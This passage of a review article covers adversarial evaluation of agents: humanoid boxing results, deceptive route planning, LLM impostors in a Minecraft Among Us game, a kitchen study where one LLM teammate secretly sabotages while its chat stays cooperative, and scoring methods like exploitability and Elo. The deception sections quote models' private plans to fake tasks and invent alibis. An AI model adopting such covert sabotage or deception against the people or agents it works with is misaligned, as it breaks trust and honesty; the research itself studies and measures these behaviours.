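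The boxers learned through neural fictitious self-play. Each boxer has one network that learns to beat the current opponent and another that learns to imitate the first network's past behaviour. The second network averages the old policies, whereas ordinary fictitious self-play and PSRO keep them separate.

RoboStriker beat all eight of its baselines. It won 68.52% of bouts against fictitious self-play, 76.24% against simple self-play and 100% against a version that learned to control the joints directly. A bout ended when any part of a robot other than its feet touched the ground. Yin and colleagues report these win rates as averages over 20 rounds of 4,096 bouts. An earlier version of *RoboStriker* (Yin, Cao and colleagues, 2026) gave the same rates but described them as averages over 20 bouts, which is much less plausible because 20 bouts can only produce multiples of 5%.

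These baselines are useful for finding out which parts of the method help, but they are a weak test of how RoboStriker would do against a different kind of boxer. Only two of the eight controlled the joints directly. The other six apparently used RoboStriker's decoder, so they would have shared any weakness in how it keeps its balance.

### How X-Box beat it

*X-Box* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, November 2026) introduced a boxer that runs on four humanoid models, including the G1. Its boxing policy picks from 17 commands, such as a left hook, a step or a dodge, and a separate network carries out the motion on each robot. The boxer trained with ten rounds of PSRO. A robot loses if it falls or leaves the ring. Otherwise, the number of valid punches decides the bout.

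Liu and colleagues ran X-Box against RoboStriker in 16,384 simulated bouts, 1,024 for each of the 16 pairings of robots. They also built a baseline that kept X-Box's commands and body control but replaced PSRO with neural fictitious self-play, the type of method RoboStriker uses. The results were very different:

| Outcome for X-Box | Against RoboStriker | Against the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Wins | 97.62% | 63.57% |
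| Wins because the opponent fell | 90.91% | 3.01% |
| Wins because the opponent left the ring | 6.71% | 20.14% |
| Wins on points | 0.01% | 40.43% |

The 0.01% represents a single bout. X-Box beat RoboStriker almost entirely by staying upright while RoboStriker fell, and there was very little boxing to score.

The rules somewhat favoured X-Box. Its policy receives its position relative to the centre of the ring, and its training penalised leaving the ring. RoboStriker's published observations and rewards don't include a ring. This matters little to the overall result, because X-Box would still have won 90.9% of bouts if every ring exit had counted against it. The baseline, which had the same information about the ring as X-Box, also left the ring more often than RoboStriker did, perhaps because its bouts lasted longer.

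The choice of robots doesn't explain the result either. Yin and colleagues trained RoboStriker only on the G1, yet X-Box won an average of 99.6% of bouts when RoboStriker controlled a G1, and all 1,024 bouts when both systems controlled G1s. RoboStriker got its best results on the Adam Pro, one of the other three robots. Liu and colleagues do not explain how they ran RoboStriker on those three.

X-Box does not seem to have trained against RoboStriker either. Liu and colleagues describe training it only against its own saved policies, so it was not a targeted opponent in the strict sense. However, the two papers share six authors, who designed X-Box with RoboStriker's limitations in mind. For example, they chose a fixed list of commands partly because searching a compressed motion space like RoboStriker's tends to leave a policy repeating one behaviour.

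Liu and colleagues also staged 18 bouts between real robots, using two of the four models, neither of which was RoboStriker. No robot fell, but the robots couldn't measure punch force, so the bouts produced no win rates. Each robot calculated the position of its own fists and sent it to its opponent, which a real adversary would be unlikely to do.

### Why did RoboStriker keep falling?

RoboStriker fell in nine out of ten bouts against X-Box, although its earlier version had scored 0.942 out of 1 on a measure of how upright it stayed. It may have learned to box only against opponents like itself and failed against an unfamiliar one, but the bouts are also compatible with other explanations.

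PSRO is unlikely to explain X-Box's success. When both boxers controlled a G1, X-Box won every bout against RoboStriker but only 46.3% against the baseline, which won 53.6%. The baseline used the same type of self-play as RoboStriker, so the main difference between X-Box and RoboStriker must be something else, probably the body control, the commands or the rewards.

*RoboStriker* and X-Box rewarded punches and the outcome of the bout very differently. In the earlier version of *RoboStriker*, landing a punch had a weight of 50 and the outcome, which depended on who fell, had a weight of 0.3. X-Box's training gave at most 2,500 for a punch and 5,000 for the outcome. *RoboStriker*'s rewards still gave its robots some incentive to stay up, because a fallen robot can't land more punches, but the incentive in X-Box was much stronger.

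Unfamiliarity alone also seems insufficient to cause falls. The baseline rarely fell against X-Box, although Liu and colleagues do not report training the two against each other. This is only partial evidence, because the two shared a set of motions, so X-Box would have been much more familiar to the baseline than to RoboStriker.

RoboStriker might also have run badly in X-Box's simulator, for example because of a difference in motor settings. The two systems share authors, which makes a careless mistake less likely, but the paper reports no bouts that would rule this out. The simplest check would be to test RoboStriker in the same ring against an opponent that stands still. If it fell there too, X-Box's punches and tactics would explain little of the result. Gleave and colleagues ran a similar control by testing their humanoids against a lifeless opponent.

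A second check would be to run RoboStriker's old baselines against X-Box. If they finished in the same order as before, the original tests would have been a good guide to relative skill, even though they missed a weakness that all the boxers shared. If the order changed, RoboStriker's lead would have depended on the original choice of opponents.

For now, the net-carrying pursuer's failure against a hovering drone is better evidence than RoboStriker's results against X-Box of the danger of testing an agent only against its own training family. X-Box may simply be a much better boxer than RoboStriker, but the hovering drone's skill can't explain the pursuer's failure. X-Box's results should be read with the same caution, because its published opponents are RoboStriker, which usually fell, and a baseline with the same body control. Nobody has reported training an opponent specifically to beat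 X-Box.

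## Opponents that deceive

An agent deceives by action when it moves, waits, imitates or hides so that another agent forms a false belief, for example about where the deceiver is going or what it has just done. This depends on something the other agent doesn't know. In a drone chase or a boxing bout, by contrast, each side knows what the other wants, though a boxer may not know when the next punch is coming.

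### How movement creates a false belief

Much of the research concerns routes. A robot heads for one of several destinations, and an observer tries to work out which. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer*, describe a common model of the observer, which in simplified form is

$$P(G\mid\tau)\ \propto\ P(G)\,e^{\Delta_G(\tau)}$$

Here $P(G)$ is the probability the observer assigns to destination $G$ before the robot moves. $\Delta_G(\tau)$ is zero if the path so far, $\tau$, has been perfectly efficient for reaching $G$, and negative if it has been wasteful. If the observer starts out believing that two destinations are equally likely, and the path has been perfectly efficient for the decoy but has a $\Delta$ of −2 for the true destination, the observer gives the true one a probability of 12%.

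The formula also shows why the goal has to be hidden. If the observer is certain of the goal from the start, $P(G)$ is 1 for that goal and 0 for the others, and no movement can change the result.

*From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories* (2026) describes three ways to mislead such an observer. The robot can exaggerate its movement towards a decoy, switch between destinations at random, or keep them all equally likely. Exaggeration can deceive people. In the user studies of *Deceptive Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* (2021), exaggerated routes from two planning methods led people to predict the wrong destination for up to half of the route, while a third method revealed the destination after a quarter.

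A deception that works once may fail when repeated. Cao and colleagues find that existing methods do much worse against an observer that learns the true destination after every trip. Varying the route may help, since varied routes in *Using Markov Decision Process to Model Deception for Robotic and Interactive Game Applications* (2019) stayed deceptive over several rounds with people.

An agent with a hidden goal can take a deceptive route even if the observer watches every step. To create false beliefs about events, it also needs gaps in what others can see, because it can't credibly deny an act that everyone watched. Most of the contests described so far do little to hide either goals or events. An exception is the tracking game with lookalike distractors, where the tracker could lose sight of which figure was its target.

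### Impostors in Minecraft

*Lies We Can See* (Ahn, Kim and colleagues, 2026) introduces MineAmongUs, a test with both hidden goals and limited observation. It recreates the party game Among Us inside Minecraft, with vision-language models controlling eight players. The game secretly assigns two players to be impostors and the other six to be crewmates.

In the physical phase, players walk around a map of connected rooms and can't talk. Each crewmate has three tasks to complete at fixed stations, while the impostors try to kill crewmates without being seen. When a player reports a body or presses an emergency button, the discussion phase begins. The survivors gather in one room, speak up to three times each and vote on whom to eject. The crewmates win by finishing all their tasks or ejecting both impostors. The impostors win if they equal or outnumber the surviving crewmates, or if the match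 reaches 200 steps.

ARIA, the software around each model, handles memory and planning and turns decisions into movement. The main ablation varied these components. GPT-4.1 mini and Qwen3.6-27B each played both sides, with every pairing of 16 impostor set-ups and two crewmate set-ups repeated three times, for a total of 192 matches. The impostors won 87 of them.

### Labelling deceptive acts

Ahn and colleagues label 23 kinds of deceptive act, 11 physical and 12 verbal. An impostor may hide something real, such as by leaving the scene of a kill, or show something false, such as by standing at a task station and pretending to work. The verbal acts include inventing an alibi and accusing an innocent player.

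Two authors, who were also the benchmark's main developers, drew up the categories from 48 matches. Qwen3.6-27B then labelled matches automatically, and the abstract describes its agreement with human labels as near-human without giving a number. The introduction reports a Cohen's kappa of 0.709, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement, but the evaluation section calls the same figure a Spearman correlation. According to the appendix, kappa was 0.709 and the Spearman correlation was 0.713. The kappa between the two humans was 0.792, so the evaluation section's error doesn't affect the conclusion that the model's agreement was near-human.

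It is less clear how much human labelling the 0.792 is based on. Ahn and colleagues write that both annotators labelled all 48 matches, but also that the second annotator's labels were available for only ten when agreement was calculated. On two further matches, played by Qwen3.6-27B itself, agreement between the model and humans fell to 0.623, while agreement between the humans was 0.827.

Agreement is also easier to reach here than from watching the game, because the labelling model reads private notes that ARIA attaches to an impostor's physical actions, such as "I am faking the wiring mission at Admin to appear busy". The labels therefore record what an impostor was trying to do, whether or not any crewmate saw or believed it.

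ARIA already keeps a score for how much each player suspects every other player, which could help measure whether deception succeeds. If crewmates suspected an impostor less after watching it fake a task than at similar moments without a faked task, that would be evidence that the deception worked.

### Which acts go with winning

The table shows how often some of these acts occurred in the 192 matches, and how the number of times an act occurred in a match correlated with an impostor win:

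| Act | Times labelled | Correlation with winning |
|---|---|---|
| Checking for witnesses, then killing | 618 | +0.434 |
| Fleeing after a kill | 352 | +0.414 |
| Leaving a body unreported | 187 | +0.270 |
| Turning a player's own words against them | 286 | +0.210 |
| Stalking a victim | 1,803 | +0.208 |
| Accusing a crewmate | 1,610 | +0.164 |
| Inventing an alibi | 692 | −0.017 |
| Faking a task | 2,194 | −0.070 |

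Ahn and colleagues conclude that non-verbal deception is more closely associated with winning than verbal deception is. Their correlations support this, but they are weak evidence that deceiving crewmates helped impostors win. Impostors win mainly by killing crewmates, so any act that accompanies a kill will tend to correlate with winning.

The top row is probably close to a count of kills, because ARIA makes the impostor look behind it for witnesses before every kill attempt, whichever model is in control. The 618 labels amount to 3.2 per match, close to the 3.0 and 3.4 kills per match in a small preliminary test with the same two models. Faking a task, which is a much clearer case of imitation, had almost no correlation with winning.

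Individual matches give better examples of deception affecting the result. In one, the impostors killed a crewmate and persuaded the group to eject another. They then faked tasks for eight steps without killing anyone, and one wrote in a private plan that "killing now risks losing game". After a second kill and a second wrongful ejection, two crewmates remained against two impostors, so the impostors won.

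### How the models compare

Ahn and colleagues also ran a tournament of 1,152 matches in which each of 12 models played impostor against all 12 as crewmates. Gemini 3 Flash won 70.8% of its matches as impostor, Kimi K2.5 66.7% and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite 65.6%. Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma 4 26B had the lowest win rates, at 36.5% each. Models that won more as impostors also tended to win more as crewmates (correlation 0.71), so much of the difference may come from general skill at the game.

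The three best impostors faked an average of 12.6 tasks per match, compared with 1.9 for the three worst. The top three varied widely. The two Gemini models faked 15 to 18, while Kimi K2.5 faked only 3.8 and relied more on false claims in meetings. Across all six models, faked tasks correlated with win rate at 0.72, but with only six data points, a correlation must exceed about 0.81 to be significant at the usual 5% level.

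An agent that deceives more carefully can also lose more often. When Ahn and colleagues had GPT-5 mini reason for longer, its win rate as impostor fell from 58% to 21% over 24 matches. It kept waiting to kill until nobody could see, which gave the crewmates time to finish their tasks.

### What first-person information allows

In an early test, Ahn and colleagues gave the impostors only first-person information. ARIA gave them the positions of players who were within 36 blocks, in front of them and not behind a wall, and discarded those positions at the next step. In ten matches, five with each model, the impostors made no kills and won one match, because time ran out.

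The main experiments therefore gave both sides privileged information, consisting of the last known position of every player across the map, even through walls. Further tests with GPT-4.1 mini, with five matches per row, show what the impostors needed:

| Information given to the impostors | Kills per match | Wins |
|---|---|---|
| Camera image and positions across the map | 3.0 | 2 of 5 |
| Camera image and positions within 36 blocks | 2.0 | 0 of 5 |
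| Positions across the map, no image | 0.2 | 0 of 5 |
| Camera image and players currently in view | 0.0 | 0 of 5 |

Five matches are too few to compare win rates, but the difference in kills is large, and much of it seems to come from memory. The impostors in the second row kept track of nearby players after losing sight of them and could also sense them through walls, which was enough for two kills per match. A person would remember where a victim went without being told, so the failure reflects ARIA's design as well as the models' vision. The models also predate the strongest ones of late 2026, which may perform better.

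Privileged information changes the deception being tested because it fills some of the gaps in what agents can observe, and deception depends on those gaps. A crewmate who receives everyone's position could check a false alibi against where the speaker actually was. An impostor with the same information can find an isolated victim without searching. The results are therefore weak evidence of how well either side would do with only its own observations and memory.

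### A teammate whose chat stays cooperative

Crewmates in MineAmongUs know that there are impostors among them, but the teams in *Bad Apples in the Kitchen* (Heo, Kim and Suh, 2026) get no such warning. Four players, all running GPT-5.4 mini, have 180 seconds to make onion-and-tomato soup in a version of the video game Overcooked. They have assigned jobs and a shared chat. Each player receives a map of the whole kitchen and a record of everyone's recent actions, so only goals are hidden.

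In three of the four conditions, Player 2 has a hidden instruction to misbehave while its chat stays cooperative. It may agree to a job and then do a different one, take over other players' jobs, or leave ingredients on inconvenient tables. Heo and colleagues tuned each kind of misbehaviour to occur in about 30% of the relevant steps. With three kitchen layouts, four conditions, two versions of the monitoring instructions and 30 repetitions, the study has 720 episodes. These are the averages under the milder instructions:

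| Player 2's behaviour | Soups served | First detected (step) | Teammates named Player 2 | Named and diagnosed in one message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | 7.4 | – | – | – |
| Agrees, then does another job | 6.0 | 47 | 90% | 61% |
| Takes over others' jobs | 6.3 | 42 | 88% | 54% |
| Misplaces ingredients | 4.7 | 77 | 97% | 31% |

Misplacing ingredients did the most damage and took the longest to detect. Heo and colleagues explain that a misplaced ingredient causes a shortage several steps later, whereas a broken promise is visible at once. The same pattern appeared when they replaced the model with one from Google or Alibaba.

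The high rates of naming are weaker evidence of detection than they seem. When the software detects a possible bottleneck, it requires a player to speak and address one teammate by name. Player 2 would therefore often be named even in a kitchen where every player was honest, and the detection results include no such kitchens for comparison.

Heo and colleagues argue that teams recover only when a single message both blames Player 2 and describes the problem, as in "Player 2, the right pot only has tomatoes". This fits the ordering of the three conditions, but the evidence within each condition is weak. Among episodes with misplaced ingredients, teams averaged 5.0 soups in those with such a message and 4.7 in all those where teammates named Player 2. Clear messages might also be easier to write when the kitchen is already running well.

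The stronger monitoring instructions told players to identify who was causing a breakdown. Heo and colleagues report that these instructions raised output from 2.7 to 4.8 soups when Player 2 misplaced ingredients, but lowered it from 8.0 to 5.0 when everyone was honest. The table gives starting figures of 4.7 and 7.4 instead of 2.7 and 8.0, although both sets are averages over the three layouts under the milder instructions. The comparison for honest teams uses 30 pairs of episodes, so it may cover only a subset. If 4.7 is the right starting point, the stronger instructions raised output by only 0.1 soups when Player 2 misplaced ingredients. The drop for honest teams is large with either baseline.

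### Whether the score belongs to the deceiver or the deceived

The kitchen study comes closest to measuring resistance to deception, because Heo and colleagues held Player 2's misbehaviour roughly constant while they observed the team. It doesn't rank models by resistance, though, because the researchers changed the model for all four players, including the one misbehaving.

In MineAmongUs, the impostor's win rate depends on its skill at moving, hunting and timing as well as at deceiving. The crewmates' win rate is an even weaker measure of whether they detected deception. Of their 105 wins in the main ablation, 98 came from finishing tasks and only seven from voting out both impostors. The time a task takes is therefore important, but Ahn and colleagues give it as 90 seconds in one place and 300 in another.

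Ahn and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on records of matches that crewmates had won. This raised its win rate against impostors run by Qwen3.5-27B from 13% to 50%, but the share of impostors it ejected stayed at 19%. Training it only on correct votes instead raised that share to 38% and the win rate to 25%. A benchmark that reported only win rates would therefore have ranked the first model higher, even though it had become no better at finding impostors. Each figure comes from 16 matches, so the exact sizes of these differences are uncertain.

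In *SoMi-ToM*, Fan, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested models as observers. They recorded three language-model agents working together on 35 Minecraft tasks. In 15 of the tasks, one agent secretly obstructed the other two, for example by delaying them with irrelevant talk. Models then answered 1,225 multiple-choice questions about the recordings, and 21 people answered a sample of 245. On questions about what a player was carrying, people scored 90.0% and the best model, GPT-4o, scored 59.5%. On questions about goals and actions, asked after a full video, people scored 93.3% and GPT-4o scored 82.9%.

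None of the questions are about who was obstructing the team, and the main results combine honest and obstructed tasks. The scores therefore measure how well an observer follows events, which may help it spot a deceiver but doesn't show that it can. Models often credited an agent with collecting what it had said it would collect, even after a later message showed that it had collected less. An agent could easily fool such a model by saying one thing and doing another.

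### Language models as stand-ins for human deceivers

Neither MineAmongUs nor the kitchen study included human players. Ahn and colleagues limit their claims to "game-bounded behavioral deception", and caution is warranted even within the game because the researchers supplied some of the tactics. ARIA's planning prompt includes advice to fake tasks to blend in, even in the set-up that removes most other tactical advice. In the kitchen study, one model call chooses Player 2's actions and another writes its messages, which can't change the actions. The experimenters arranged for the friendly chat to serve as cover, so it reveals little about how a person would coordinate a lie with their movements.

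Weak models also make mistakes that few people would. In one meeting, Qwen3.5-9B's defense was "I am James, I am the Imposter". Catching such an opponent is poor evidence that an agent would catch a person. But the privileged positions give the model an advantage that no human intruder would have, so it isn't clear whether these impostors are easier or harder to resist than people.

People may also deceive in ways that a designer's list leaves out. In the 2019 study of deceptive movement, some participants moved a hand towards one target, then switched back to the other at the last moment. The researchers had started with three deceptive routes from earlier work and added this reversal to each after seeing what people did. A similar test of MineAmongUs could put people in the impostor role against the same crewmates. It would show whether the 23 categories cover what people do and whether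 the crewmates are any better at catching human impostors.

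## Turning contests into scores

RoboStriker beat all eight of its baselines and then lost almost every bout to X-Box. Both results can be accurate, because a success rate against an opponent, $U(\pi,\nu)$, describes a pair of policies and can change when the tester replaces either one.

In *RTSGAMEBENCH*, Kim, Ahn and colleagues (2026) report that their language-model agent won all of its strategy-game duels against the weakest built-in opponent, 43% against the middle one and 30% against the strongest. A leaderboard that lists a single win rate could accurately give any of these figures, depending on the opponent used.

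### Two agents and several winners

Suppose a tester runs two invented agents, A and B, against a scripted opponent, a frozen one and a targeted one:

| Success rate | Scripted | Frozen | Targeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 92% | 85% | 20% |
| Agent B | 88% | 80% | 60% |

Which agent is more robust depends on how the tester combines the columns:

| Method | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 65.7% | 76.0% |
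| 80% scripted, 15% frozen, 5% targeted | 87.4% | 85.4% |
| Equal weights, with ten near-copies of the scripted opponent | 85.4% | 85.0% |
| Worst result only | 20% | 60% |

If the scripted and frozen opponents share the rest of the weight equally, A leads whenever the targeted opponent gets less than about 10%. The weights are effectively a guess about which opponents the robot will meet. A low weight on the targeted opponent might suit a robot that carries towels around a hotel, but it would be hard to defend for a security robot. The row with ten near-copies is more worrying, because a tester who writes many similar scripts could produce it by accident.

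The targeted column also contains two opponents, one trained against A and one against B. It compares the agents under equal attack effort. The tester would have to swap the opponents to see how each agent handles the other's opponent.

Rubin (2026), in *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks*, found a similar pattern in a competitive card game. An agent that searches through possible turns before playing was about even with the champion program, ByteRL, winning 50.5% of their games. Rubin then trained an attacker against each by the same procedure. The attackers won 90.1% of games against ByteRL and 61.9% against the searching agent, a 28-point gap that the near-even head-to-head result did not indicate. The comparison is imperfect because the searching agent knew its opponent's deck when it faced the attacker but not when it faced ByteRL, and Rubin ran only one attack per agent.

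### Exploitability and its lower bound

Exploitability allows for opponents that nobody could beat, by subtracting the agent's worst score from the best worst score that any policy could achieve:

$$\delta(\pi) = v^* - \min_{\nu \in \mathcal{N}} U(\pi,\nu), \qquad v^* = \max_{\pi'} \min_{\nu \in \mathcal{N}} U(\pi',\nu)$$

Here $v^*$ is the value of the game, the score that an optimal policy can guarantee. If $v^*$ were 70% in the invented example, A's exploitability would be at least 50 percentage points and B's at least 10.

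These are only lower bounds, because a trained opponent $\hat\nu$ may fall short of the best response:

$$v^* - U(\pi,\hat\nu) \leq \delta(\pi)$$

Suppose the tester had stopped training A's opponent early, when A still succeeded 75% of the time. The estimate would be −5 points, and A would look better than B. True exploitability can't be below zero, so a negative estimate is a warning, but a tester who doesn't know $v^*$ couldn't tell that the estimate was negative.

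In a zero-sum game there is a way around the missing $v^*$. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, use the fact that it cancels when one adds the exploitability of both sides. For a pursuer $\pi$ and an evader $\nu$, the sum is

$$\max_{\pi'} U(\pi',\nu) - \min_{\nu'} U(\pi,\nu')$$

The tester trains a new pursuer against the evader and a new evader against the pursuer, then subtracts one success rate from the other. The difference doesn't show how much of the weakness comes from each side, and if the new policies are imperfect, it is a lower bound on the total.

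Timbers and colleagues also measured how much of a strategy's true exploitability a trained opponent finds. They used games small enough to solve exactly, and in two of them the opponent found between 86% and 99.6%. In a much larger form of poker, they tested it on simple strategies whose exploitability they could calculate. It found 98.9% against a player who acts at random but only 69% against one who always calls. A hand-designed poker method did worse against the random player (64.6%) but better against the caller (99.1%).

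It makes sense to try several kinds of opponent and keep the strongest. *Mean-Field Diffuser* (2026) trains three opponents by different methods and calls the result "estimated exploitability", a more accurate label than most because it makes clear that the result is an estimate.

Settings that produce a strong attack on one agent may fail on another. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, studied attacks on the sensor readings of simulated walking robots, where there is no opponent in the scene but the tester still has to find a strong attacker. They trained one type of attack with 432 different settings against each of six agents. The strongest 5% of settings for one agent overlapped little with the strongest 5% for another. A tester who tunes an attack on one agent and reuses the settings on a second will therefore tend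 to underestimate how exploitable the second agent is.

Andam and colleagues trained 2,328 attackers per agent. One agent's score fell from 5,666 undisturbed to −89 under the strongest attack, while another's fell only from 4,054 to 4,028. They show that using the mean or median over attackers can rank an agent with catastrophic failures first. They recommend reporting either the minimum or the average over the worst few per cent of attackers; the average depends less on a single result. Either way, every agent should face the same number of attackers, because adding attackers can lower a minimum but never raise it.

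Even exact exploitability doesn't measure how hard a weakness is to find. Timbers and colleagues point out that a strong chess program with one obscure losing line is as exploitable as a program that always resigns, because a best response beats both every time. They suggest also reporting how much training the attacker needed. The attacker that beat KataGo needed a great deal, whereas beating the resigning program takes none.

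### Why one rating can mislead

Contests between many agents often end in an Elo rating, the system best known from chess. It gives each player $i$ a number $r_i$ and predicts that $i$ beats $j$ with probability

$$\hat p_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(r_j - r_i)/400}}$$

A player rated 100 points above its opponent is expected to win 64% of their games. After each game, the loser gives points to the winner, and gives more if the result was a surprise.

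The Elo formula assumes that strength is transitive, so if A beats B and B beats C, A should beat C. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) uses rock, paper, scissors to show how Elo fails when strength isn't transitive. If one player always chooses rock, another paper and the third scissors, and they meet equally often, each wins half its games and all three get the same rating. Elo then gives both players in every pairing a 50% chance of winning, although each pairing always has the same winner.

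If a second player who always chooses scissors joins, rock beats two of its three opponents, paper beats one, and each scissors player wins once, loses once and draws once. Elo ratings settle when each player's predicted total of wins equals its actual total. The duplicate scissors player therefore moves rock to the top, about 183 points above paper. With that gap, Elo predicts that rock will beat paper 74% of the time, although paper always wins.

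Real programs form such cycles too. In data that Balduzzi and colleagues analysed, one version of the Go program AlphaGo beat a second version in 70% of games. The second version beat another program, Zen, every time, and Zen beat the first version in 60% of games. Elo predicted the wrong winner in two of the three pairings. *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity* (2024) proves that without transitivity, the long-run ratings depend on how often each pair plays. An organiser can therefore change the ranking just by changing the schedule.

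Elo can also work well. *Game Arena* (2026) found no cycles among eight language models over 31,472 games of Werewolf, a game of hidden roles, and its Elo ranking agreed with rankings by several other methods. Kim and colleagues found that the Elo order of their four agents matched the order from games against built-in opponents. Evaluators can't know in advance whether Elo will work for their agents, so they have to look at the pairwise results first.

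A cross-play matrix keeps the result for each pairing of agent and opponent in its own cell. A reader can look for cycles in it, find each agent's worst opponent or apply different weights, none of which is possible from ratings alone. *AgilePE*'s matrices, for example, showed that one pursuer was getting worse against an old evader while improving against the current one.

Balduzzi and colleagues propose summarising the matrix of results in a way that duplicate players can't distort. They treat the matrix as a game in which each side picks a player, solve for the optimal mixture of players and score everyone against that mixture. With two identical scissors players, the mixture is one third rock, one third paper and one sixth each of the scissors players, so all four tie, just as the three would without the duplicate. But no summary can include an opponent that nobody trained, so the worst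 result in an agent's row is only an upper limit on how well the agent would do against a best response to it.

### A pursuit game with a known answer

The uncertainty about trained opponents goes away if someone can solve the game. *MADR* (Teoh, Tonkens and colleagues, 2025) solves a simplified chase in which two vehicles move at 0.5 metres per second in a 6 × 4 metre area and can only choose how sharply to turn. The pursuer wins if it gets to 0.36 metres or closer to the evader within three seconds.

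Six numbers describe the whole situation: each vehicle's two coordinates and its heading. The numerical solution works backwards from the end of the game over a grid of these situations. At each grid point, it calculates how close the pursuer can get if both sides turn as well as possible from then on. The result shows which starting positions are safe for the evader and provides a near-optimal reference policy for each side.

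MADR trains a neural network to approximate the same solution, with help from simulated chases. Teoh and colleagues compared it with DeepReach, which trains a similar network without the chases, and ISAACS, in which a controller and its adversary learn together by trial and error. MADR-Follow is a version of the pursuer that stays close to the evader when it can't yet catch it. The entries are capture rates from 100 starting positions that the solution classifies as narrowly safe:

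| Evader | Reference pursuer | MADR-Follow | MADR | DeepReach | ISAACS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 10% | 6% | 10% | 0% | 6% |
| MADR | 17% | 13% | 17% | 1% | 7% |
| DeepReach | 71% | 70% | 58% | 45% | 63% |
| ISAACS | 60% | 56% | 55% | 20% | 32% |

Both DeepReach players do poorly against the reference players. The reference pursuer catches the DeepReach evader 71% of the time, and the DeepReach pursuer never catches the reference evader. When DeepReach plays itself, the capture rate is 45%, which looks like an even contest between two competent players. A tester with only this pair could not have known that both were poor. *AgilePE*'s real flights have the same limitation because they used a single pair.

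MADR comes close to the reference on both sides. Its evader's 17% is worse than the reference evader's 10%, but with 100 starts the difference could be chance.

The reference is also imperfect. Every start was supposed to be safe, so an optimal evader should never be caught, yet the reference pursuer caught the reference evader in 10% of chases. This is probably because the grid and time steps only approximate continuous motion, which matters most for starts that are barely safe. The reference pursuer also plays well against an optimal evader but isn't tailored to the particular mistakes of a weaker one, so a pursuer trained specifically against the ISAACS evader might catch it more than 60% of the time.

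The study also includes a misleadingly high score. ISAACS classified only 0.37% of a test region as dangerous, when the true figure was 7.51%, yet its overlap with the true solution was 0.928 out of 1. Measuring overlap on the safe states gives that number. These states make up more than 92% of the region, so missing nearly all the dangerous ones lowered the score very little.

Nobody can run this check on a full robot because the grid would be too large. A grid with 50 points for each of six numbers has about 16 billion points. The drone game in the same paper needs 20 numbers, or about $10^{34}$ points. Two boxing humanoids, with 29 joints each, have a combined 116 joint angles and speeds, not counting their bodies' positions. The method also assumes that both sides know the full situation, which robots with cameras don't.

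Teoh and colleagues had no solution for the drone game, so they could only test learned and planned policies against each other. The best pursuer caught MADR's evader in 7% of chases. This could mean the evader is excellent or all the pursuers are weak.

Simplified games can still help by checking the method used to train opponents. If that method finds nearly all of an agent's exploitability in a game with a known answer, its failures to exploit a full robot are somewhat more informative. Small board games also provide a known reference point. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021) uses a program that plays Hex perfectly on boards up to 9 × 9 and sets that program's Elo rating to zero, so every other rating shows the distance from perfect play.

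### Uncertainty over episodes and opponents

Suppose agent A's 85% against the frozen opponent comes from 100 episodes. Abuelsamen (2026), in *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, recommends the Wilson interval for such rates, which for $s$ successes in $n$ episodes, with $\hat p = s/n$ and $z = 1.96$, is

$$\frac{1}{1 + z^2/n}\left(\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}\right)$$

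The 95% Wilson confidence interval for A's 85 out of 100 runs from 76.7% to 90.7%, and B's 80% lies well inside it. With 100 episodes per cell, A's leads of four and five points could both be chance. B's 40-point lead against targeted opponents is too large to be chance, but that result covers only the two opponents tested.

With small samples, the conclusion can also depend on the confidence level. Kim and colleagues' agent won 14 of 20 duels against its strongest rival, and they note that the 90% interval for its win rate lies above 50%. The 95% interval starts at 48%, so at that level the result doesn't rule out evenly matched agents.

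More episodes narrow these intervals, but only for the opponents in the test. Over 10,000 games, Rubin found that one version of the searching agent beats ByteRL 51.35% of the time, with an interval from 50.37% to 52.33%. This result does not measure how either agent would perform against a third player.

A tester who wants to generalise to opponents of a certain kind has to treat the opponents themselves as a sample. With $K$ opponents and $n$ episodes against each, the variance of the average success rate is

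$$\frac{\sigma_b^2}{K} + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{Kn}$$

where $\sigma_b^2$ is the variance in the agent's true success rate between opponents and $\sigma_w^2$ is the average variance between episodes against the same opponent. Increasing $n$ shrinks only the second term.

Suppose an agent succeeds 70% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 15 points between opponents:

| Opponents | Episodes against each | Total episodes | Standard error |
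|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100 | 300 | 9.0 points |
| 3 | 10,000 | 30,000 | 8.7 points |
| 30 | 10 | 300 | 3.7 points |

Running a hundred times as many episodes barely reduces the error, while spreading the original 300 over more opponents cuts it by more than half. Pooling the 300 episodes without accounting for the opponent in each would give an error of 2.6 points for the top row, less than a third of the true error. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found an understatement of the same size in a reading test for language models, where many questions shared a passage. Abuelsamen similarly argues that claims about how robot hands handle unfamiliar objects require tests on more objects, and that repeating trials on the same few can't replace them.

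Another reason to train targeted opponents repeatedly from different random seeds is that a single run may miss an agent's weakness. If each run has a 20% chance of discovering it, five runs will all miss it about a third of the time, and ten runs about a tenth of the time. If all five miss it, running a million episodes against those opponents won't reveal it. Training a new opponent can take hours or days, while a new episode takes seconds, but some of the computing time now used for extra episodes would be better used to train extra opponents.

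### Collisions, delays and doing nothing

Two invented courier robots have to carry a parcel past an opponent that tries to block them:

| Outcome in 100 episodes | Robot C | Robot D |
|---|---|---|
| Delivers the parcel | 60 | 2 |
| Collides with the opponent | 25 | 0 |
| Runs out of time | 15 | 98 |

If a tester counts every episode without a collision as a success, robot D wins by 100% to 75%, even though it has mostly learned to stay where it is. Any score that rewards an agent for not losing encourages this inaction, as does a training reward with a heavy penalty for contact. Abuelsamen describes a simulated humanoid whose reward for imitating human motion was highest when it never touched the object it was meant to handle.

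Counting only deliveries fixes this but treats a crash and a delay as the same failure, even though a crash is probably worse for the opponent's owner. Reporting completion and collisions separately is better. In CoMaTrack-Bench, the separate collision rate suggests that the second dog acted mainly as an obstacle.

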